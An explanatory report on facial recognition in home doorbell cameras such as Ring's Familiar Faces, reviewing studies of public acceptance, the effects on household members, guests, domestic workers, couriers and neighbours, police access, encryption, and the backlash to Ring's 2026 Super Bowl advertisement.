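Participants who liked the idea of a face lock said it would help when their hands were full, or avoid the risk of a stranger using a lost key. One approved only "if it would only recognize the people living in the home", a condition an ordinary doorbell camera can't meet. Among those who objected, one saw no point in a face lock for anyone who didn't live in a fortress. Others did not trust any technology to guard their possessions, or feared that a malfunction would let someone in.

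Across all the contexts, people wanted control over their face data. They worried about where a company would store it, who could see it and whether the company would sell it. One participant observed that people can't replace their face as easily as a stolen credit card. Some felt better about face unlocking on phones and laptops because the data stays on the device.

Trust in the operator also mattered, and people accepted face recognition more readily from banks than from restaurants or the makers of unfamiliar apps. Usefulness and comfort were closely correlated (0.76). This may mean that people accept intrusion in return for a benefit, or that people who dislike a use are reluctant to call it useful.

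Seng and colleagues call a use "active" if people consciously interact with the system and "passive" if they don't. A resident who steps up to a face lock is using it actively, while a courier scanned by a doorbell is involved only passively. This makes the courier's situation closer to the tracking scenarios, which had some of the lowest scores. But doorbells might well score higher, because a shop that follows customers from shelf to shelf collects far more information about them than a doorbell collects about a courier.

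### Asking people about places they had just visited

Seng's participants had to imagine each situation. Zhang and colleagues made the situations more concrete through experience sampling, in which people answer questions during their daily lives. In 2019, 123 people in Pittsburgh each spent ten days with a phone app that tracked their location. When participants visited a café, for example, the app showed them a realistic way such a place might use cameras, though the café did not necessarily do so. They then reported how surprised and how comfortable they were, whether they would want notice, and whether they would allow the practice.

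The researchers collected answers on 2,328 occasions, about 19 per person. The purpose of the camera mattered most. Participants would have allowed ordinary surveillance cameras with no analysis software in nearly 70% of answers, compared with barely 20% for software that recognises employees and predicts their productivity from their mood.

Compared with ordinary surveillance, the odds of refusal were about 3 times as high for recognising known criminals, 5.5 times as high for using a face instead of an ID card, and 29 times as high for predicting a customer's health. Someone with a 30% chance of refusing an ordinary camera would therefore have about a 56% chance of refusing the first use, 70% the second and 93% the third.

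People were also more likely to refuse in libraries, restaurants and petrol stations than in large public places such as stadiums, and less likely to refuse at stations and bus stops. The theory of contextual integrity would predict this pattern, although it doesn't explain why people were so likely to refuse at petrol stations.

The study has no results for face recognition at a friend's front door, because the app had no scenarios to show participants when they were at home or visiting friends. The sample was also young and highly educated, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

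No one seems to have repeated any of these three studies with home cameras in 2025 or 2026. The answers about face recognition date from 2019, six years before Ring introduced Familiar Faces, and people may feel differently now that ordinary doorbells can recognize faces.

### What makes a scan feel more or less intrusive

Researchers have tested some features of home cameras by changing the wording of a scenario and comparing people's answers. These experiments measure reactions to a description of a camera rather than to the camera itself.

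| Feature | Likely effect on perceived intrusion | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor placement | Raises it | None |
| Naming the person | Raises it, depending on the purpose | None that separates naming from purpose |
| Longer retention | Raises it if storage is indefinite | Mixed, and not about homes with face recognition |
| Notice | Lowers it | Mostly favourable, but mainly about device owners |
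| Local processing | Lowers it for owners | Indirect, from other devices |

The evidence on camera placement is the weakest. In the U.S. News survey, more people accepted cameras for watching parcels than for watching service providers in the home, but the two uses differ in purpose as well as place. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), domestic workers in Britain said the number and position of cameras in their employers' homes meant they could not be themselves. An outdoor camera is easier to get away from, but it scans many more people.

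It is hard to tell whether people object to being identified or to how the information is used. Khatun and colleagues cite research in which most smart home users were very uncomfortable sharing video or identifying data, and less uncomfortable sharing data that showed only that someone was present. But in Pittsburgh, people objected at least as much to advertising based on an anonymous estimate of their race as to advertising based on their identity. Some considered the anonymous version racial profiling. A proper test for doorbells would compare how people react to the alerts "Person", "the visitor who came on Tuesday" and "Chris" for the same visit.

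The two studies that varied the retention period seem to disagree. Apthorpe's respondents strongly disliked indefinite storage, while Zhang's participants were about equally likely to refuse whether the operator deleted footage immediately, kept it for 30 days or did not specify a period. Perhaps people mind indefinite storage much more than storage for a month. Zhang's result is also imprecise, since immediate deletion could have nearly halved or more than doubled the odds of refusal compared with keeping footage for 30 days.

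How often the camera collects data may also matter. Khatun and colleagues describe a study by Lee and Kobsa in which people were often less comfortable with continuous collection than with one-time collection. A courier who passes the same doorbell camera every week is somewhere between these two cases.

Notifying people generally helps. In Apthorpe's survey, notifying the owner significantly changed the score in at least 85% of comparisons. Seng and colleagues found that people were more comfortable with tracking at public events if the scenario gave public safety and law enforcement as the reason. That result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the study included so many comparisons that it could be a fluke.

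Bystanders often get no such notice at home. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) reviewed the privacy policies of 20 leading doorbell and camera brands and found that they often dealt poorly with bystanders, making owners responsible for bystanders' privacy without giving them the tools to protect it.

The case for local processing comes mainly from research on other devices. Apthorpe's respondents were nearly as comfortable with data going to other devices in the home as to the owner's family. In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 412 voice assistant users in China and interviewed 40 of them. Perceived risk rose sharply when data left the home network, and again when it went from the service provider to third parties. Anonymizing the data helped little, particularly with third parties, because people doubted that companies would do it.

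Owners would therefore probably find a camera less intrusive if it compared faces locally, on a home network that feels safe to them. It is less clear that couriers would, since to them the network belongs to a stranger. A survey could test this by describing the same doorbell, with and without local processing, to both owners and couriers.

None of these experiments varied accuracy, although people worry about it. *Facial Recognition* (Zhang, Feng and Sadeh, 2021), a companion paper on the Pittsburgh study, reports concerns about errors and bias, and about a "dragnet effect" if cameras with face recognition become widespread.

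Accuracy is hard to study with scenarios. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) notes that rating scales are too coarse to compare similar numbers of false matches, and that conventional scenarios do not easily show what people would give up to have fewer. Researchers could ask people whether they would prefer a doorbell that gives a wrong name once every five days or one that fails to name one extra visitor every day.

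### Getting used to cameras or giving up

People who have encountered face recognition tend to object to it less. In Seng's study, people who believed they had encountered a scenario were about half a standard deviation more comfortable with it. In Apthorpe's study, people who owned a smart home device were slightly more accepting under most conditions, but never enough to turn a negative average positive. Apthorpe and colleagues speculate that familiarity explains why fitness trackers scored better than door locks.

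But neither study shows that exposure changed anyone's mind. People who unlock a phone with their face have usually chosen to, and those who dislike the idea still type a PIN. Choice is a less convincing explanation for the difference in comfort with tracking in shops. In the scenario with no stated reason for the tracking, comfort was 3.3 among people who thought it had happened to them and 1.7 among the rest. Even there, people who hate the practice may avoid such shops, and few customers can know whether a camera has recognised them.

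Zhang and colleagues followed the same people for ten days, which makes their study better evidence of change. Participants became less surprised by the scenarios but more likely overall to refuse them, although some came to see benefits. By the end, 60% reported greater awareness of how organisations could use face recognition. Exposure in this study meant reading and thinking about face recognition several times a day. Someone who walks past a neighbour's doorbell for years without knowing that it recognises faces isn't prompted to think about it in this way.

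Some participants also grew tired of notices. At the start, 51% wanted to know every time they came within range of face recognition, but by the end 44% of that group wanted notices less often. This is understandable, since a courier who passed three such doorbells a day would get about 15 notices in a five-day week. One participant had become "desensitized" and now found the idea normal, despite still wanting privacy. Another wanted a notice every time to avoid growing complacent.

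Across the 2,328 answers, whether a person wanted notice barely predicted whether they would allow the scan (the correlation between wanting notice and refusing was 0.05). A company would therefore be wrong to assume that people who don't ask for notice approve of being scanned.

People are more likely to be resigned when they have no practical way to refuse. One of the domestic workers in Britain, who also described physical mistreatment, said "I don't have a choice". A courier who refused to approach a door might lose their job.

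Researchers can't reliably tell whether people have grown comfortable with a camera or given up objecting just by asking if they still mind it. The rise in general support for face recognition that Morning Consult measured between 2019 and 2025 could also reflect either. Researchers could learn more by offering regular visitors an effortless way to opt out, with no effect on their work, and counting how many of those who had stopped complaining used it.

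## What household members, visitors and neighbours expect

How easily people can object to a home camera depends mostly on their relationship with its owner. A guest can ask a friend to turn the camera off, but a courier can't ask at every door, and a nanny who complains may lose the job.

Four studies published between 2019 and 2022 looked at these relationships, mostly through interviews and focus groups. They covered home cameras or smart devices in general and found very little about face recognition. Ring has offered alerts that name the visitor since December 2025, such as "Mom at Front Door" (Jungco, 2025, *Amazon's Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions*), but no one seems to have published a field study of them.

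Any account of what facial recognition adds to an owner's relationships with household members, visitors and neighbours is mostly inference. The main difference is that it saves the owner effort. An owner who wants to know when a lodger came home last week can search by name instead of watching the clips.

### Whom people would switch a device off for

In *I would have to evaluate their objections*, Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) studied "incidental users", people who come across smart devices that somebody else owns and controls. They ran five focus groups with 21 people, then surveyed 386 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and race. Of the survey respondents, 91% had been incidental users. The survey asked whether people would turn off or move their own devices if they learned that the devices made someone uncomfortable.

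| Who is uncomfortable | Yes | It depends | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| A visiting friend or relative | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Someone working at their home | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| A neighbour | 29% | 16% | 55% |

The question gave a package delivery person as an example of someone working at the home. About half of the respondents would therefore refuse a delivery person outright, twice the share who would refuse a visiting friend.

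These answers are only a rough guide to cameras, because the question covered everything from voice assistants to light bulbs. Switching off a doorbell camera removes the protection the owner bought it for, which is a bigger sacrifice than muting a speaker for an evening. More people might accept turning off face recognition while keeping the camera on, but the survey didn't include that option.

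Respondents who were more enthusiastic about the devices were less accommodating. They rated four types of device in each of five places, and those who disliked none of the 20 combinations were about two thirds as likely to accommodate others as those who disliked them all. People who pay extra for face recognition are presumably more enthusiastic than average, so the table may overstate how many of them would accommodate others.

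Many who answered "it depends" wanted to hear the reason first. One respondent would refuse a cousin who was "paranoid about big brother listening in" but might agree if the objection was cultural. A focus group participant thought giving any reason was risky, because "you become suspicious just by you voicing your privacy concerns".

Few people seem to have this conversation. When the survey asked what people had done to feel more comfortable around smart devices, 54 described unplugging, muting or covering one, 30 had changed their own behaviour and only six had talked it over with the other person. The question was optional, so the true numbers are probably higher. Still, an owner who has had no complaints can't conclude that nobody minds.

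### Partners and children

Owners can learn most about the people they live with, who pass the camera every day. Engadget's *I am my own spy* (2020) describes how its writer got an alert while away in Las Vegas, opened the app and saw that it was only the writer's husband. Missing him, the writer kept watching and heard him switch from YouTube to a computer game. The writer describes this as spying on him "without really meaning to do so".

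Face recognition might have prevented this if the writer had turned off alerts about family members. But a suspicious owner could still look up a husband's past movements in the recordings labelled with his name.

*Monitoring Pets, Deterring Intruders, and Casually Spying on Neighbors* (Tan, Wong and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 Americans about how they use home cameras. Nearly all had a camera at home, and the researchers generally looked for people with more than one, so the participants probably liked cameras more than most people do.

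Even so, some had changed their behaviour because of a relative's camera. A 19-year-old who lived with her mother walked to another block to say goodbye to friends, in case her mother was watching or listening through their outdoor camera. If the camera had sent alerts naming the people it recognised, the walk would still have hidden her friends, but her mother would have known exactly when she got home.

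A father in the study used to say "let's check the cameras" when he thought his nephew was lying about chores. He began doing the same with his own children, but stopped because he didn't want to use the camera "as a weapon". He had also felt pressure because his mother-in-law, who lived with him, could open the app. He reflected on that pressure only after the family moved house and stopped using the cameras.

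### Guests

In *Privacy perceptions and designs of bystanders in smart homes*, Yao, Basdeo and colleagues (2019) asked 18 people in seven focus groups what it was like to be around somebody else's devices. Participants discussed a security camera in an Airbnb, a voice assistant bought by a relative and an internet-connected toy at a child's playdate, none of which involved face recognition. They then designed their own privacy tools. *A Bystander's Dilemma* (McDonough, 2019), by one of the researchers, gives a longer account of the study.

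When participants knew and trusted a device's owner, they felt able to ask the owner to turn it off. They worried more about devices whose owners they hardly knew, but found it harder to ask. One participant unplugged his father's device, but felt he couldn't do this in anyone else's home.

Most participants accepted outdoor cameras but were much less comfortable with indoor ones, which suggests that many guests would accept an ordinary doorbell camera. When they imagined a dinner party at a friend's house, they expected a security camera to keep recordings only briefly, and hoped the owner would watch them only if something was stolen or broken. A doorbell that keeps a named guest's profile for years and lets the owner search for that guest's visits goes well beyond these expectations.

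Many of the participants' designs would spare guests an awkward conversation. The researchers combined these ideas in an app called "Alias Mode", which shows guests what devices are in the house and lets them send the owner a request. If the owner accepts, the devices recognise only the owner and people the owner has chosen, and blur or disguise everyone else. The software would still have to scan a guest's face to keep it out of the recording.

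The father in Tan's study took a simpler approach, unplugging an indoor camera and laying it face down when a guest came to stay. He didn't ask first because he didn't want the guest to feel pressured to agree to being filmed. The guest could also see that the camera was off, which is impossible when the owner only changes a setting in an app.

The study's finding about recognition came from a woman whose doorbell camera regularly mistook her friend's husband for her own, which she put down to the two men dressing alike. She told her friends about it as a joke, and her husband once tried to fool the camera by dressing as the other man. People who know each other well may find a false match funny, but the same mistake could cause serious trouble for a couple who didn't trust each other.

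### Domestic workers

Parents have good reasons to watch the people who look after their children. One woman in Tan's study used her cameras to identify an act of abuse by her daughter's caregiver. Another checked footage of her nanny and housekeeper. When she saw something she disliked, she raised it with the nanny without mentioning the camera, because admitting she had watched would be "detrimental" to their working relationship. The nanny therefore could not ask for the footage or explain what it showed.

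All the domestic workers interviewed for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* were concerned about cameras collecting information about them and monitoring their performance. One now refuses to work in a house with cameras. Many also saw benefits, such as footage that could settle a disagreement with an employer, though this would help a worker only if the employer was willing to share it.

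Respondents to Cobb's survey viewed smart devices slightly more favourably in homes where they worked than in their own, which seems to conflict with the interviews. But 264 of the 386 respondents never went into other people's homes for work, and only 49 had seen a camera while doing so. Most were imagining the situation, so the interviews are better evidence of what it is like. According to *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), most research on domestic workers and smart homes comes from Western countries. It may therefore miss places where workers have even less power to refuse.

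Face recognition would give an employer a record of arrivals that could serve as a timesheet. If a cleaner arrived at 8:00 wearing a hood, the system might not recognise them until they came back from a trip to the car at 8:20. The employer might then believe the cleaner was late, and the cleaner would have no access to the record. An honest employer could also use the record to confirm that a worker had stayed longer than agreed.

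Employers may also choose safeguards that don't suit their workers. *Who Cares?* surveyed 761 people in the United States about sharing bystanders' data in four situations, including domestic work and an overnight visit to a friend. Those answering as bystanders preferred different protections than those answering as owners did. What people accepted depended most on who would receive the data and why, as the theory of contextual integrity would predict.

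### Couriers

Nguyen and Zelickson (2022) interviewed delivery drivers and doorbell camera owners from across the United States for *At the Digital Doorstep*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They focused on Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver parcels in their own cars as independent contractors. Their main finding was that customers use doorbell cameras to act like the drivers' bosses by monitoring, instructing and punishing them.

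In *What the era of "doorbell surveillance" means for delivery drivers*, Nguyen told McCarty Carino (2022) that one customer checked the app three to five times a day when expecting a delivery and watched the driver at work. Other customers told drivers where to leave parcels, and some reported drivers to the retailer or the police, or posted the footage online. The drivers always noticed the cameras, and some waved at them or put parcels down more gently. One driver apologised on camera after knocking something over.

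Some drivers welcomed the cameras because they work alone in unfamiliar places, and footage could protect them if a customer attacked them or wrongly accused them of theft. Most drivers objected to customers using footage to shame them in public, according to Breen's *Report Reveals Controversy Surrounding Video Doorbells*. Breen describes a TikTok video, watched by more than 1.3 million people, of an Amazon driver apparently having a breakdown. One driver asked why customers didn't just complain to Amazon.

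VICE's *Ring Cameras Are Being Used to Control and Surveil Overworked Delivery Workers* quotes Nguyen and Zelickson, who argue that supervising deliveries used to be a labour cost for Amazon and now brings in revenue, because customers pay for the cameras and do the supervising themselves.

However, Data & Society goes too far in calling managing workers the "primary use in practice" of doorbell cameras. Interviews about deliveries can show that customers use the cameras this way, but not that this is their main use. All of Tan's participants wanted to deter intruders, and many also used their cameras to check on pets or children.

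Facial recognition would let an owner link separate deliveries to the same courier. An owner annoyed by a dropped parcel could label the driver's face and search that driver's other visits for more mistakes. This would affect a postal worker with a regular round more than a Flex driver, who has no set route and may not return to the same door for months.

Some customers wanted to see couriers' faces even before doorbells could recognise them. A former delivery driver in one of Cobb's focus groups said a couple of customers had told him to look up to one side so they could see his face, which left him "kind of creeped out". A food delivery driver in Tan's study parked out of view of customers' cameras to keep some anonymity. This hides her car and part of her walk, but a doorbell camera will still capture her face up close if she goes to the door.

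### Neighbours and two kinds of norm

Neighbours have the least influence over a camera, though it may film them every time they leave home. Two of Tan's participants fairly regularly used their cameras to listen to their neighbours' conversations. One of them, the 19-year-old who hid her own goodbyes from her mother, thought this was acceptable because she wasn't recording.

Being filmed can also help a neighbour. A man in one of Cobb's focus groups learned that a neighbour's camera pointed at him only after someone stole a bicycle from his back yard. He was delighted, because the footage had caught the thief, although another participant doubted that the camera's position was legal.

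Some owners considered their neighbours before anyone complained. One participant in Tan's study removed his doorbell camera when he realised it had a full view of the door opposite. Another asked his neighbours before installing cameras and excluded their yard from the area that triggers alerts.

What most people do (the descriptive norm) and what most people approve of (the injunctive norm) both affect how people judge a neighbour's camera. Yao and colleagues list perceived norms among the factors that shape bystanders' views, but a bystander can easily mistake common behaviour for approved behaviour. If every house on a street has a doorbell camera, for example, a new resident will probably assume that the neighbours like the cameras.

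This assumption may be wrong, because people who dislike the cameras often say nothing. One of Tan's participants thought that friends on his porch wouldn't mind his camera, since people in 2021 should expect to be filmed. The 19-year-old explained her neighbours' silence differently: "you can't just tell someone to take their stuff down". A street could therefore fill with cameras that many residents dislike.

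Residents can't see whether their neighbours use face recognition, so someone who counts the Ring doorbells on a street will probably overestimate how many households do.

*The Smart Doorbell Check*, a Dutch scheme from AMS Institute, tries to establish whether neighbours approve. Owners answer four questions, including whether the neighbour knows about the doorbell's settings and is satisfied with them. Those who can answer yes get a sticker to put beside the camera. None of the questions mentions face recognition, but the scheme could easily add one about whether it is on.

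Acceptance surveys, such as Hizam and colleagues' study of face recognition at home, usually measure "social influence" as other people's approval, not their behaviour. This measure would therefore miss a buyer who copies a neighbour, and it doesn't cover whether neighbours approve of the camera scanning them.

Neighbours watch some people more than others. A Mexican American woman in Tan's study avoided Ring's Neighbors app because nearly everyone people posted about seemed to be Black or another person of colour. Black delivery drivers told Nguyen and Zelickson that they felt neighbours watched them more because of their race. Facial recognition might reduce false suspicion if it showed the owner a familiar name, but it could increase suspicion of people who are not enrolled, such as a Black resident from the next street who appears only as a "New Face".

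### Coercive and protective uses

The most harmful use of named alerts at home would probably be to control a partner. An account holder could look up when their partner came home each day for the past month, and get an alert whenever a particular friend visited. On Ring, the partner couldn't delete their own profile. The way the feature works makes this abuse possible, but no one appears to have measured how often it happens.

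A doorbell camera would give an incomplete record, because it records people's faces as they arrive but usually only the backs of their heads as they leave. An indoor camera facing the door could fill the gap. Errors would make the tracking worse, because if the system misidentified a delivery driver as a former boyfriend, the partner being tracked might have to explain a visit that never happened.

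Whether an alert about a child is acceptable depends largely on the child's age. Few people would object to a parent getting an alert that a nine-year-old is home from school. The same alert about a 17-year-old who comes in at midnight can be a reasonable precaution or a means of control, depending on what the parent does with the information and whether the teenager knows about the alerts.

People can use the same feature to protect themselves from a known abuser, as in Consumer Reports' example of a stalking ex. The alert works even if the owner is away and the visitor never rings the bell. The owner needs to have the ex's face in the library, from a photo or an earlier visit, and to make sure the ex can't still log in to the account, particularly if the ex installed the doorbell.

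Any rule that a camera may recognise only people who have agreed has a serious problem, because an abuser could refuse to let a victim's camera recognise them. An exception for people with a court order against someone would partly solve this, but many victims never obtain one.

Cameras can also help disabled people and those who care for them. A woman in Tan's study looks after her husband, who has Parkinson's disease. She used to take him drinks every half hour and ask her daughter where he was. Now she can watch for falls from a distance "without making him think that I'm hovering over him", though her husband might see it differently.

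Some people might need face recognition to identify visitors. A blind resident could hear who was at the door before opening it, and someone with memory loss could see a visitor's name. These benefits are plausible, though field studies don't seem to have tested them with home cameras. Blind people are also bystanders, and may not be able to see a camera or the sign beside it. The title of a study of bystanders with visual impairments, *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022), puts their case well.

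Camera makers could hinder some coercive uses by letting every adult in a household see and delete the record of their own movements. A controlling partner would then find it harder to track someone in secret, and people could still use the camera to watch for an ex who lives elsewhere. But this would do little for a person whose partner can forbid them to delete anything.

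## Where face data can go and how the public reacted

When Chris visits a house where Familiar Faces is on, Ring's system keeps a video of the visit and a face template. Anyone who opens the video can see Chris's face and whoever came along. People can't learn anything by looking at the template, but software can use it to identify Chris in other recordings.

Ring (2025) told EFF in writing that it encrypts face data, restricts access to it, keeps it in isolated databases and does not use it to train its software. Outsiders can't easily check these assurances, and Ring's past handling of video gives some reason for caution.

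### Employees, hackers and shared users

In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and using them to train algorithms without consent. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review*, the charges covered 2017 to 2020, when hundreds of contractors in Ukraine had almost unrestricted access. One employee watched thousands of recordings of female customers in intimate parts of their homes for several months, until a colleague found out.

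Ring settled for $5.8 million, so the allegations never went to trial. The order also required it to delete data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, as the privacy group EPIC reported in *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for "Egregious Violations of Users' Privacy"* (2023). The FTC later sent 117,044 customers a total of more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each. Ring denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems years before the FTC began its inquiry, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon's Ring and FTC Settle Charges of Privacy Violations*.

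The case was about video, and Ring had no face recognition at the time. No one appears to have reported similar misuse of face templates. But an employee with the same access today could do more harm, because names attached to recordings make it much easier to follow one person.

The FTC alleged that hackers gained access to about 55,000 Ring customer accounts in attacks in 2017 and 2018. They used credential stuffing, which means trying passwords stolen from other websites in case people have reused them. Some shouted racist insults at children through the cameras, and some threatened a family with physical harm unless it paid a ransom. Ring has since made two-step verification mandatory. A hacker who got into an account with Familiar Faces might also learn who lives in the house and when they usually come home.

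In 2026, Ring began introducing a new encryption system that should make a stolen password less useful. According to Ring's white paper on the system, *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), signing in will no longer be enough to watch recordings, because the phone or computer must also hold the right key. The paper covers video and does not mention face templates, so it is unclear whether someone with a stolen password could still open the library of faces.

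Shared users, such as a partner or lodger, have the owner's permission to watch. Under the new system, they can't open recordings made before they accepted the invitation, and they lose access if the owner removes them. But someone with access to a whole location automatically gets access to any camera the owner adds there later. An owner who shared a location when it had only a front doorbell might add a living room camera a year later and forget that the same person can see it.

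### How police get footage and identify faces

Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* separate account details from "content", which includes video. Police need a warrant for content unless there is an emergency or the owner agrees to share it.

| Route | What police can get | Who decides | When the owner finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena to Ring | Account details such as name, address and billing information | Ring checks that the demand is valid | Normally before Ring hands anything over |
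| Search warrant to Ring | Account details and any video Ring can open | A judge | Normally before |
| Emergency request to Ring | Urgently needed information, including video Ring can open | Ring | Normally after |
| Request to the owner | Clips the owner selects | The owner | At once |

The emergency route applies when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Senator Markey's office reported that Ring had used it 11 times in the first part of 2022. In *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder and chief executive, told David Pogue that such cases were very rare but would not give a number. EFF (2024) doubts that Ring and the police can reliably judge what counts as an emergency. Eleven disclosures is very few for a company with tens of millions of customers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the number has grown without current figures.

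Police can get footage from far more cameras by asking owners. In January 2024, Ring stopped letting them send requests through its app, but it brought back a version of the feature the next year. EFF's *Amazon Ring Cashes in on Techno-Authoritarianism and Mass Surveillance* (2025) criticised that decision and a plan to let police ask for live video.

The current version, Community Requests, is open to about 2,000 local police departments. A detective posts the time, place and details of a crime, and the app shows owners what their cameras recorded in that period. Owners can send a clip or ignore the request. According to Pogue, the process involves no face recognition, and it helped police catch the gunman in the Brown University shooting. But once an owner sends a clip, the police can pass it to other agencies, and the Mozilla Foundation found no way for the owner to have it deleted.

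Once police have the clip, they can run their own face recognition on it, whether or not the owner uses Familiar Faces. An officer picks a frame with a clear view of the face and searches for that face in a database, such as a police mugshot database or Clearview AI's collection. The software returns possible matches, which the officer has to check, especially if the picture is dark or blurred.

Police could learn from Ring's face data how often the camera had recognised Chris and on which dates. Ring's guidelines don't mention face templates or the names attached to recordings. Both seem closer to content than to billing details, so police should need a warrant to get them, but Ring could make this clear by adding a sentence to the guidelines.

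### Could Ring find one face on every camera?

EFF asked whether Ring would be technically able to identify every camera that had detected a particular person if police compelled it to, and whether Amazon had discussed this with police. Ring answered both questions with just "No" and did not explain what prevents such a search.

The obstacle is probably how Ring has organised its data, because Ring already makes the same comparison within each household's library. If the same software makes every household's templates, Ring could in principle compare Chris's template with all of them, unless the way it separates and encrypts the libraries prevents this.

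A nationwide search would produce many mistakes. Suppose that a million homes each store 20 faces and that the false match rate is 1 in 10,000. Searching all 20 million faces for one person would return about 2,000 wrong matches. Searching 100 homes in one neighbourhood would return an average of 0.2. The smaller search would be accurate enough to be useful both to the police and to someone stalking a former partner.

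Critics doubt that Ring's answer will stay true. EFF argues that a feature for recognising a friend at the door "can easily be repurposed tomorrow for mass surveillance". Amazon's plans have changed before. In 2019 it told Markey that face recognition was a "contemplated, but unreleased feature" of its cameras, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon says it's considered face scanning in Ring doorbells* (2019). It released such a feature six years later. Amazon also said in 2019 that it had no plans to coordinate the feature with its police partnerships, and there is no evidence that it has done so since. This history makes a policy change plausible, but it doesn't show that one is coming.

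### What encryption and local processing protect

Ring announced Throw Away the Key Encryption, or TAKE, in August 2026. The company is introducing the system in phases from September and will eventually make it the default for all customers. Until a customer moves to TAKE, Ring's cloud services can open the videos they store for that customer.

Under TAKE, the key that encrypts the video changes every five minutes. Ring holds a copy of each key in an isolated part of its cloud, which releases the key only to run features the owner has switched on. After 24 hours, Ring destroys its copy and keeps no backup, but the owner's devices keep theirs. If the owner later plays an old clip, the app may give Ring the key again for as long as the processing takes. Older cameras can't encrypt video this way themselves, so Ring's servers do it when the video arrives.

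Ring's optional end-to-end encryption is stricter, because the company never receives a key. But without a key, Ring's servers can't recognise faces in the video. According to Ring's help page, turning on this encryption disables Familiar Faces, along with person detection, video search and access for shared users.

| Protection | Who can open the video | Face recognition | What the company can give police with a warrant |
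|---|---|---|---|
| Ring's earlier default | Ring, the owner and shared users | Works | Watchable video |
| TAKE | The owner and shared users; Ring's software for 24 hours | Compatible features arrive during the rollout | Encrypted files and account details |
| Ring's end-to-end encryption | The owner | Disabled | Encrypted files and account details |
| Faces and video both kept at home | The owner and anyone the owner lets in | Works if the device supports it | Account details, if the company has any |

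Ring's software can open each recording made under TAKE for the first 24 hours, although the police guidelines state that Ring has no access to the video. The company has built barriers to stop its staff from using the keys for anything else, but it is unclear whether a court could order it to use them during that time. After that, police with a valid demand would get encrypted files, a Ring spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*). They would then need the owner's help, or perhaps a warrant for the owner's phone.

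TAKE probably protects face templates less well than video. To recognise a visitor next month, Ring's servers must still be able to read that person's template then, so Ring can't delete the key after a day. Ring has told customers that it will give police only "non-video information" from accounts with TAKE. Taken literally, that includes face templates, although Ring's example is basic subscriber details.

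Owners can choose the encryption for each camera separately. A family could use end-to-end encryption in the living room, where the recordings are most private, and keep face recognition at the front door. A courier would benefit less from this arrangement, because their face appears only on the front-door camera, which has weaker protection.

Ring's end-to-end encryption conflicts with its facial recognition because Ring chose to match faces in the cloud. Apple's system matches them on a hub in the home, so it can offer both. Consumer Reports notes that other makers also combine smart features with end-to-end encryption.

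Local processing keeps face templates off the company's servers, so its employees can't browse them, hackers who break in won't find them, and the company can't search every customer's library for one person. But the owner can still send a clip to the police, post it online or show a neighbour how often a particular person visits. Police can also try to obtain the camera or hub itself. A maker that controls the camera's software could move face matching to the cloud in a later update.

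Even when face data stays in the home, the video may be stored elsewhere. In January 2026, someone abducted Nancy Guthrie from her home in Tucson, Arizona, and disconnected her Google Nest doorbell. She had no paid subscription, so she could not have watched the recording herself. Investigators still recovered video of a masked, armed suspect from what they called "residual data located in backend systems", according to the Mozilla Foundation. In this case, many people will be glad that Google still had the footage, because if the only copy had been on a memory card in the doorbell, the kidnapper could have taken it.

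### The Super Bowl advertisement

Most of these questions drew little public attention until 8 February 2026, when Ring advertised its Search Party feature during the Super Bowl. The 30-second commercial showed a family finding its lost dog with the help of neighbours' cameras.

Search Party starts when someone uploads a photo of a missing dog. Software searches video from nearby outdoor Ring cameras for an animal with similar size, fur and markings. If it finds one, it alerts the camera's owner, who can send the clip, contact the family or do nothing. Siminoff told Pogue that more than 100 customers had got their dogs back in the first 90 days. Ring had announced the feature the previous September, and he recalled no controversy about it then.

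Two days after the game, EFF warned that Ring could combine Search Party with face recognition. Search Party looks only for dogs, across many homes, and Familiar Faces recognises people using only one household's library. Together, they could look for a person across a neighbourhood. Chris Gilliard, a privacy expert, told 404 Media that the advertisement tried to "put a cuddly face on a rather dystopian reality". On 11 February, Markey urged Amazon in a letter to discontinue Familiar Faces.

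On 12 February, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, a company that sells number plate cameras and software to police. Flock would have helped run Community Requests by verifying police requests and keeping a record of them. Many people feared that footage would reach US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was then carrying out aggressive raids. Flock denied working with ICE but, according to Fortune (2026), maintained that police departments own their data and that it can't stop them from sharing it.

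Ring called the cancellation a joint decision and said the project would have taken more time and resources than expected. Janjevic (2026) noted in *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry* that the statement did not mention Search Party. The integration had not started, so no Ring video had gone to Flock. Community Requests continued with another police supplier, Axon. Ring gave up a partnership that worried many people but kept both features that EFF feared it might combine.

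Ring's main defence was that Search Party can't process human biometrics. When asked about tracking people, Ring spokesperson Emma Daniels said that the features "are not capable of that today" and that she knew of no plans to add that ability. The following week, Siminoff gave a series of interviews, which Holman (2026) described in the New York Times as an apology tour, or perhaps an explanation tour. He said that critics were overreacting and did not know how the feature worked, and stressed that owners decide whether to share each clip. He regretted the animation of beams coming out of every house.

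Siminoff was right that the owner controls sharing, but this only partly answers the objection, because the software searches the video before the owner makes any choice. Ring had also switched Search Party on by default, according to Techdirt's *Ring's Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash*. If a similar feature looked for people, it would already have found Chris by the time the owner could refuse to send the clip.

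TAKE might not prevent this either, because it lets Ring's software open recent video for any feature that is active on the account, which would presumably include a people search that was on by default.

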